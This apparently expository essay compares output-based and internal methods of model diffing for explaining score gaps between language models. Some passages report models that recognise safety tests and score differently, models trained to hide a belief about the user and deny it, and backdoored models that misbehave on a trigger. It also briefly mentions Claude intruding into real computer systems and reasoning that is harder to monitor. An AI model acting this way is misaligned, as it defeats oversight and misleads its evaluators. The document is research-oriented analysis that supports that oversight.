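The Transformer and Based, a hybrid of convolutions and a simplified form of attention, first record at the position of the 3 that this token follows a C. At the final C, they then search for that record. Mamba, a state-space model, does nearly as well without storing the link between C and 3 at the 3's position. Further tests showed that Mamba forms the link with a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task.

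Bick and colleagues found that large pretrained models of both types gather and pick out information in the same way. They attribute the disagreement with the other study to its very small networks and artificial task. That seems reasonable, so a mechanism established in a small network needs testing again in a large one before it can explain a gap on a real benchmark.

### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

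Safety scores raise the same question of cause. A newer model may behave better on a safety test because its behaviour has improved or because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, to track how behaviour linked to recognising tests emerged during training.

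If a model's features for recognising tests grow stronger as its safety scores rise, test recognition may be raising the scores, but both could also result from the same general improvement. To check, researchers can suppress those features and rerun the safety tests, then do the same with unrelated features as a control. If the safety score falls only when the recognition features are suppressed, some of the improvement probably depended on test recognition.

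## Whether looking inside reveals more than comparing outputs

Researchers can test an explanation by suppressing a feature, but they need to have an explanation first. Those who study models' internals argue that activations contain differences that no prompt happened to bring out. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that crosscoders will find "unknown unknowns", differences that nobody thought to look for. Others argue that a capable language model can find the same differences by reading both models' answers, using far fewer resources and without access to the weights.

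An internal difference between two models can affect their benchmark scores only by changing their answers. In principle, the answers therefore reflect every difference that contributes to a score gap, though they may not reveal what caused it. In safety work, however, a difference that has not yet affected any answer may be the most important one to find.

### Two ways of reading the same answers

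*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It then used two pipelines to turn the answers into hypotheses, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

In the first pipeline, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. Software groups differences with similar meanings, and Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis. The pipeline drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

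The second pipeline feeds the prompts and answers to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a sparse autoencoder attached to one of its layers. For each autoencoder feature, the pipeline counts how many answers from each of the compared models activate it, then selects the features with the largest differences. Gemini turns these features into hypotheses.

This autoencoder takes as input Llama's activations while Llama processes the finished answers, not the activations of the two models being compared. Both pipelines therefore compare outputs, and the study does not test whether examining the compared models' internals would reveal more.

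Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, Gemini judged which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. If it picked the predicted model on c of n prompts and the other model on w of them, then

frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w)

Earlier work combined how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right into a single score, something like (c − w) / n, where c is the number of prompts on which the behaviour appears in the predicted model, w is the number on which it appears in the other model, and n is the total number of prompts. Suppose a behaviour appears on 50 of 500 prompts, always in the predicted model. Its score is 0.1. A behaviour that appears on all 500 prompts, but in the predicted model only 275 times, also scores 0.1. The score therefore doesn't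 distinguish a hypothesis that rarely applies but is always right from one that always applies but is barely better than chance.

One pair was Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both pipelines detected that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, but it was right on all 17. Only that pipeline detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

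Another pair was the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. The language-model pipeline reported that the preview used tables to organise information, whereas the autoencoder pipeline identified the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them.

The two pipelines performed similarly overall. Both averaged above 87% accuracy on the fine-tuned models, though on the Gemini versions the autoencoder pipeline averaged 72% and the language-model pipeline 63%. They differed most clearly in how abstract their descriptions were, with the language-model pipeline averaging between 3.8 and 4.3 on a five-point scale and the autoencoder pipeline between 2.4 and 3.5.

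These measures don't account for differences that a pipeline missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and judged the hypotheses in both pipelines, so any weakness it has in either task would affect both.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can easily miss a rare difference. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes "diffing agents", language models that choose their own prompts to look for differences between two other models. An agent starts from a seed prompt and has ten turns, in which it can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It must then report one difference that held up under further testing, or report that it found none. The team ran 50 agents on each pair of models, giving each agent a different seed prompt.

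An agent that checks many patterns can easily mistake random variation for a real difference. The team therefore told the agents to assume that the models were identical until the evidence ruled it out, and tested the agents on pairs of identical models as a control. The false positive rate was generally low, though the team thinks it could be lower.

To test whether agents could find real differences, the team gave one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only when a trigger was present. For example, the copy might have to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks. An agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the trigger, with a quarter for a version that was too narrow.

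The agents often solved these puzzles fully or partly, but they were better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. One agent got full marks for reporting that the model answered English prompts of up to about 175 characters in French. In another puzzle, the model switched to British spelling when a prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 seed prompts had any. The agent reported only that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and scored zero.

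The team also compared these agents with similar ones that could question only one model. It planted subtler habits this time, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or a different indentation in Python code. The agents that could compare two models almost always did better. In one case, the indentation changed whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent comparing two models noticed the change in indentation but not the trigger. The other agent reported that the model called all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may be true but was not the planted habit. Comparing models helps, but this experiment doesn't show whether comparing outputs works better than comparing internals.

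On real pairs of Gemini models, the agents found a mixture of quirks and faults. Asked for a fast way to calculate Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose different algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". It also met exact word and character limits every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed them and sometimes overlooked an indentation error in Python code because it misread a line break as a space. These examples come from the three most interesting findings for each pair, which another Gemini model picked from nearly 50. They held up when the team spot-checked them.

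### The assumption that both studies missed

Both studies also examined a model with a hidden trait, and neither found it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had trained some versions of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user was a woman and others to assume the user was a man, and all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. The training data included 500 questions whose right answer depended on gender, examples of the denial, and ten times as much unrelated chat. They checked the training with new two-choice questions that a model could answer reliably only if it knew the user's gender. The original model scored near chance, and the trained model did about as well as a model that had been told the gender.

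When Kempf and colleagues compared the female-user version with the original Gemma, both pipelines missed the assumption and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, repetition and invented facts. Google DeepMind's agents also missed it. They found that the trained model wrote single paragraphs with little formatting and answered logic puzzles without showing its work.

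Kempf and colleagues blame the prompts. They used another language model to screen their 1,000 prompts, and it rated only 57 as likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. They collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Less than 7% of either model's answers appeared to assume a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check on 513 especially suitable prompts gave the same result. The trained model did show the trait when they asked it questions to which the user's gender was directly relevant, such as what to wear to a wedding.

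The judging was unreliable too. Two answers about travel in Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but Gemini labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. An unreliable judge doesn't fully explain the miss, though, because a large change should still have shown up across more than 11,000 answers per model.

Google DeepMind's team suspects that many models trained to have a single odd trait are slightly "lobotomized", and that this damage is easier to notice than the trait. That fits what the agents found, but it doesn't fully excuse them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change many things at once, so a useful method has to find more than the most obvious difference. Each agent reported a single finding and could stop once it had one, so many may have stopped after noticing that the answers were shorter. An easy improvement would be to tell later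 agents what earlier ones had found and ask them for something else.

The explanations are compatible, and each better fits the study it came from. Kempf and colleagues measured how rarely the trait appeared in responses to their prompts, which largely explains why their pipelines missed it. The agents could have asked about wedding clothes but apparently had no reason to, because they had already found other differences.

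Kempf and colleagues also suggest that someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. That may be right, but neither study tested it. Cywiński and colleagues found that internal readings helped another language model guess the user's gender, although an output-only method did better, with a success rate above 90%. With both methods, the guesser only had to choose between two genders, which is much easier than discovering that the model makes any assumption about gender.

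There is also reason to doubt that looking inside the model would help on the WildChat prompts. Cywiński and colleagues found that a model could refuse to reveal its secret without activating its internal representation of the secret, so the internal signal appeared in only some of the answers. A model summarising a news article may be even less likely to represent the user's gender. A direct test would be to train a difference autoencoder on the original and trained Gemma models, using the same 1,000 prompts, and check whether it learns a feature for female users.

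The output-based methods missed the trained Gemma's belief about the user, but they found its habit of skipping the working, which may matter more for explaining a score gap. If the trained Gemma did worse than the original on a maths benchmark, that habit would be a much more likely cause than the belief.

### Where internal readings have an advantage

The case for looking inside is stronger when a model's activations contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined whether 11 models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Probes trained on the models' activations generally told the two apart better than the models did when asked. For one model with a billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while the model's stated answers were right 51% of the time, about the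 same as guessing.

However, the two numbers measure different things, and a probe could succeed merely because test prompts are worded differently from ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would be with a separate language model that reads the same prompts. If that model could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones as well as the probe did, the activations would have added little information.

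Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a model has a hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Measuring activations along this direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers had not used the trigger to construct the direction. The detector can flag the trigger when it appears in a prompt, but researchers can't use it to identify the trigger in advance.

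*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information about the activation. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They also included traits of the user, such as gender, when these could be inferred from the conversation.

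On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines. This is a fairer comparison than the probe study because the agents had to carry out the whole investigation. But diagnosing one model's problem differs from explaining why one model scores higher than another. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true.

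### Access, cost and differences that move a score

Many of the gaps people care about most are between models whose weights are private. Only Anthropic has the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, and only OpenAI has those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing the models' internals would require the two companies to cooperate, but any customer can collect answers from both models.

A method that compares only outputs can be used regardless of the models' architectures. A crosscoder, which compares internal activations, can also be used on models with different architectures, especially if some of its features are reserved for each model. Researchers must then remove features that only appear to be exclusive to one model.

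Comparing outputs also takes much less compute. For each pair of models, Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from 2,000 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, which is at most about two million tokens. The SimPO study trained each of its crosscoders on 200 million tokens. Generating a token takes more compute than reading one, so the difference in compute is less than a hundredfold, but training a crosscoder also takes specialised work. However, researchers can reuse a trained crosscoder to investigate many behaviours, and can steer the model with its features to test what causes those behaviours.

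The cheaper methods also have a serious weakness, because most of the differences they find concern style. The hypotheses from Kempf and colleagues' pipelines averaged between 1.8 and 2.7 on a five-point scale of how interesting a difference would be if confirmed. The team also looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most and again found mainly formatting, much as BehaviorBox had found tabs and commas. Formatting such as tables and headings can win arena votes, but it hardly affects scores on a test that checks only the final number.

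Some of the agents' findings could affect a score directly. A model that always meets exact word limits will do better on a benchmark that enforces them, and one that misreads line breaks will lose points on bug-finding tasks. But neither study connected its findings to an actual score gap.

This would be easy to try with benchmark questions as the prompts. Suppose a stronger model gets 60 questions right that a weaker one gets wrong, and the weaker one gets 20 right that the stronger one gets wrong. A language model could read both models' answers to all 80 and list the recurring differences. If it found that the weaker model had stopped early on 30 of its 60 failures, a tester could give that model more tokens and see how many of the 30 it then answers correctly. A crosscoder might later show why the model stops early, but the tester wouldn't need one to fix the problem.

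### What Anthropic now expects from internal methods

Anthropic has invested heavily in looking inside models, but its aims for that work are now more modest. For years its interpretability team tried to explain completely how neural networks produce their behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team was concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from full reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described in December 2025.

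Anthropic now monitors its models in production using tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also examines the model's internals when investigating incidents, such as Claude's intrusions into real computer systems, often to find out what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation influenced its decision. These investigations are more like explaining a single wrong answer than explaining a gap across hundreds of questions.

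Lindsey's strongest argument for looking inside models is that their outputs are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer comparing transcripts from two such models may see the same brief reasoning followed by different answers, with no sign of where one went wrong.

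The models that read the answers are also improving. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model would probably find more patterns in the answers. So the advantage could shift toward either method, and it may well differ by task. But even a better reading model can't recover a step that neither of the models being compared wrote down and that left no trace in the answer.

### A blind trial with known causes

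Settling the dispute requires a trial that applies both approaches to the same pairs of models, run by organisers who know why one model in each pair scores higher. As a partial precedent, Anthropic had one team train a model with a hidden objective, then had four other teams investigate it without knowing what the objective was. That exercise used only one model, and the trial would need many pairs with measured score gaps.

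The organisers could start with two copies of one model and give one more arithmetic practice, leaked answers, a habit of stopping early, or damaged attention heads. They would then confirm the cause by removing it and checking that the gap closed. Some pairs should have no real gap, so that teams lose marks for inventing explanations. Others should have two causes, since real models rarely differ in only one way.

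One group of teams would only be able to prompt the models, while the other would also get the weights but have to base its explanation on internal evidence. Both would get the same budget and working time, and the cost of training any crosscoder would count against the budget. Repeating the trial at several budgets would be useful, because a small one might cover thousands of prompts but no crosscoder. Each team would name the most likely cause of the performance gap and predict how many points the gap would shrink if that cause were removed. A third group would be free to combine both kinds of evidence, to test whether they work better together.

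The test models would need careful preparation to avoid favouring either internal methods or output comparison. Narrow training can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without mixing in unrelated chat, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on one of them. Side effects such as much shorter answers can mislead teams that read outputs, as happened with Gemma. Google DeepMind suggests using diffing tools while building test models to find and limit such side effects.

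The trial would also have to be fairly large. Suppose one approach identifies the true cause in 70% of pairs and the other in 50%. If their successes are independent, the trial would need nearly 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible with small open-weight models, but the result might not carry over to the largest models, whose score gaps may have many interacting causes.
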